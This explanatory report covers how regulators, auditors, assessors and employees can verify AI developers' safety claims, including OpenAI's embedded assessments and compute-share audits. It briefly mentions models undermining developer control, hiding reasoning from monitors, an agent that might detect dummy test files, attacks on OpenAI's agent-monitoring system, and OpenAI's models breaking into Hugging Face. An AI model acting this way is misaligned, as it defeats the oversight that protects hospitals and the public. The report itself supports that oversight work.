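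On the first day, patients and hospitals can read the two entries that concern them most directly, and they can complain about the second while the developer still has time to change it.

The developer should mark each entry it withholds with a note such as "One entry on biological safeguards, withheld for security until 90 days after the repair." Readers can then see how much is missing and roughly when to expect it. If the developer misses the June date for the repair, the regulator can ask why and decide whether the public needs to know about the delay before the repair is finished.

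The regulator also needs the power to overrule the developer's choices about what to withhold. Otherwise the developer could label the file leak a security matter and hide it for nine months. But government offices can be broken into too, and Kolt and colleagues say that only recipients able to protect sensitive information should receive it. An inspector could read the list of 40 improvements at the developer's office without taking a copy.

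The last entry needs the most care because the condition about the rival could do the most good and cause the most legal trouble. If both companies gave their dates only to the regulator, the regulator could tell each one whether the other was waiting. The companies would still need to ask the competition authorities first, since passing messages through a third party doesn't by itself make an agreement lawful.

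## How outsiders can check a published plan

A regulator that reads the developer's whole plan for fixing the leaking agent still has to decide whether to believe it. The developer might claim that it put six engineers on the repair, that it finished by 1 July, or that the agent now leaks fewer files. Staff records could confirm that the engineers worked on the repair, but not that the agent is any safer.

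The hospital could test the claim about leaks itself by giving the agent 3,000 jobs with dummy files and watching its own network for uploads. If the agent still leaked once in a thousand jobs, the hospital would have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no leaks. A clean result would be good evidence that the repair worked, unless the agent could tell that the files were fake. The hospital would need about three million jobs to test a claimed rate of one in a million equally well. No such test exists for a rare catastrophe, so outsiders have to rely more on evidence about the developer's efforts.

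### Counting publications

The easiest evidence to collect is what a company publishes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The author gave each title to a Gemini model, which estimated how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to the share of each company's publications classed as safety over time.

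Anthropic's share of safety work fell steadily, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The author concluded that someone who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank them equally.

The author also gives reasons for caution. A paper in an index differs from a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seems to post less readily than Anthropic. Anthropic may also be doing as much safety research as before while writing more about products such as Claude Code. If a company published ten safety posts and ten others one year, then ten safety posts and thirty others the next, safety's share of its posts would fall from 50 to 25 per cent without any cut in safety work.

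The count also appears to have missed Anthropic's separate alignment site, the only place the company puts many of its safety posts. Companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so the count leaves out much of the work that competes with safety for staff and chips. It can show that a company produced some safety research, but it is poor evidence of what share of the company's resources that research took.

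### Grades and trackers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, asks reviewers to grade AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of the six areas. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received failing grades.

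OpenAI led the remaining area, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. The Index came out in July 2026, the month OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The grade could still have been fair, since a company can test for more dangers than its rivals and also have more dangerous models or weaker containment. But a high grade for assessing risk isn't evidence that the risk is low.

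The reviewers draw partly on companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside groups, including METR, Apollo Research and the US and UK AI safety institutes, had tested its o3 model before release. Reviewers can check such an answer by asking the testers, but if a company said that 15 per cent of its compute went to safety, they would have nobody outside the company to ask.

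People who track voluntary commitments look for public evidence that a company kept each promise. Some of the commitments that 15 AI companies made to the White House in 2023 are easy to track, such as the promise to publish reports on what their models can do. The companies also promised to invest in protecting model weights and to prioritise research on risks to society. Trackers can find a company's announcements about this work, but not how much it invested or which work it gave lower priority.

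Commitments are also hard to score when a company publishes no evidence about whether it kept them. If a tracker counts missing evidence as a broken promise, a company can improve its score by writing more blog posts. Counting it as unknown gives a company that did nothing the same result as one that did the work privately.

### OpenAI's four outside assessors

An assessor inside the company can see more. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

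Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for undermining their developer's control.
2. Strong tests do not provoke them to do so.
3. They have not tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about it, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second, broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

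Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right, and it makes Goodfire's role more useful for fixing models than for checking OpenAI.

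The table compares the terms for Apollo and Transluce with those METR has at Anthropic, where it began similar work in October.

| | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff or time | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December | Six people |
| Access | Agreed models, code, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see |
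| Off limits | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Anything OpenAI has not approved | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
| Publication | Two reports, with confidential details removed | One report, on released models only, with non-public details removed | No approval needed; narrow redactions |

#### What the assessors may publish

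Under the arrangement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions, a right the paper calls "meta-transparency".

The rule is stricter for information from conversations with employees. According to the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI won't attest to this and Apollo can't find the records, Apollo can't report it. It can say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was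 missing, but probably not what it was.

In its pilot assessment of OpenAI, Transluce controls the text of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders have the fewest other ways to learn about. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the unredacted findings will go to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the cost of compute. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

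These terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its post about the evaluation.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI also published principles for outside assessments, which include time to fix problems before the findings are published. This is sensible for a security flaw. But if an assessor found that a company had halved its safety team, a delay would mainly give the company time to prepare its reply.

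### The September pledge and what followed

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI also approves the members of some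 assessment teams. Transluce's terms let OpenAI screen team members for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims.

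OpenAI is right that the practice is new, and it has good reasons to protect its secrets, but Anthropic gave METR much broader access a month earlier. UA.News reports in *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* that six METR staff have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. NDTV reports in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and that METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. This suggests that a developer could keep Altman's pledge. OpenAI may still expand the access in 2027.

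Anthropic does not give every evaluator these terms. It has three tiers of evaluators, and so far only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

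Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes security specialists who disagreed about the METR arrangement. John Strand, who owns a security company, called it exactly the oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while whole areas go unreviewed.

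Short investigations can find problems, but a lack of time makes it harder to conclude that nothing is wrong. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research finished three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that limited access to models, limited information and little time can make outside evaluations less rigorous.

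Researchers at Nightingale said in December that limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding in its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that happens, readers should treat the result as inconclusive, not as a pass.

#### Whether anyone checks budgets or priorities

The four remits OpenAI describes don't cover its safety budget, its schedule or the order in which it works on risks. thezvi notes that they also don't include testing whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A second Transluce study, planned for early 2027, comes closest, as it would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. That information could show whether OpenAI applies its release criteria as written.

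METR has a wider remit at Anthropic, covering safety practices and risk management as well as models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR could therefore probably report that a safety team was too small for its task or that a roadmap goal was slipping. But the announcement includes no promise to review either, and METR's published reviews of Anthropic up to early November are about misalignment, automated research and monitoring, not budgets or schedules.

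### Reports by employees

Employees may know about a broken promise months before an assessor arrives. A safety researcher knows whether her team got the chips it was promised, how often managers refused its requests, and whether her colleagues have been moved to product work. Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, not an evaluator, first told the public that the team was short of compute.

But she probably can't verify a compute share by herself. Even if she knows her team used 3 million GPU-hours, she would also need to know how much the other safety teams used and the company's total. Someone who runs the computing clusters might know the total but not which jobs were really about safety. To check the percentage, an outsider would need reports from both people, or one report specific enough for an auditor to know where to look.

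Employees also need to know that they won't lose their jobs for reporting. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) found that, of the companies it graded, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy. Staff and outsiders can see from a published policy what it protects, but not whether managers follow it.

In 2026 OpenAI fired three safety employees who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. He takes no position on whether this was justified, but worries that the firings will discourage others from speaking to assessors. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, later called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

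Employees who report false claims about a safety budget would need whistleblower protection even when they can't show that a catastrophe is likely, which California's SB 53 doesn't provide. They would also need someone outside the company who is allowed to see confidential records, since otherwise they must stay silent or leak documents to a journalist. Apollo could fill this role for OpenAI's staff, but only employees on the approved list can speak to it in confidence.

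### Auditing a compute share

Suppose the developer of the leaking agent reports that it used 15 per cent of last year's research compute for safety, or 90 million of 600 million GPU-hours. A financial auditor could check the 600 million total by asking the companies that sold or rented chips to the developer, just as auditors ask a bank to confirm a company's cash.

No supplier knows what each job was for, though, so the auditor would need the developer's own records to check the 90 million. A reasonable list would be:

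1. contracts, invoices and electricity bills for all the developer's chips, to establish how many hours they could have run;
2. the log of every computing job, with its team, its start and end, and the number and type of chips;
3. the rules for labelling a job "safety", and every later change to a label or a rule;
4. the code, settings and results for a random sample of jobs;
5. requests for compute that managers refused or delayed.

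The developer has to label each job at the start. If it labels jobs at the end of the year, it can keep relabelling borderline ones until it reaches 15 per cent. Best-effort labels like those behind Anthropic's July estimate would be a weak basis for an audit.

The auditor can check a random sample of jobs, since she can't read the code for every one. Suppose she picks 300 jobs labelled "safety", giving larger jobs a proportionally higher chance of selection, and finds that 60 were ordinary product work. She would estimate that about 20 per cent of the reported safety compute was mislabelled, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The true safety share would then be about 12 per cent, and probably between 11.3 and 12.7. She would also have to sample the other jobs, in case the developer had missed some safety work.

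Even if she finds no errors, the 15 per cent figure could still mislead readers. The table lists four ways this could happen, any one of which would be enough.

| What the developer did | Share on a stricter count | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Counted 60 million hours spent training the model to follow instructions | 5% | Labelling rules and sampled jobs |
| Left 400 million hours of final training runs out of "research" | 9% | Job log, compared with total capacity |
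| Ran all the safety work on old chips, a third as fast as the others | 5.6% | Chip types in the job log |
| Counted every chip reserved for safety, although half the reserved hours went unused | 8.1% | Start and end times in the job log |

The auditor could catch all four if the developer had to publish its definitions and she also had to report the stricter figures. If her only task were to confirm that the developer had followed its own rules, she might have to approve the 15 per cent figure.

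The timing could mislead readers too. If the developer released its new agent in June and did most of its safety research in December, the 15 per cent figure would be correct for the year, but little of the work could have made the agent safer before hospitals started using it. The auditor would see this only if she compared the job log with the release date.
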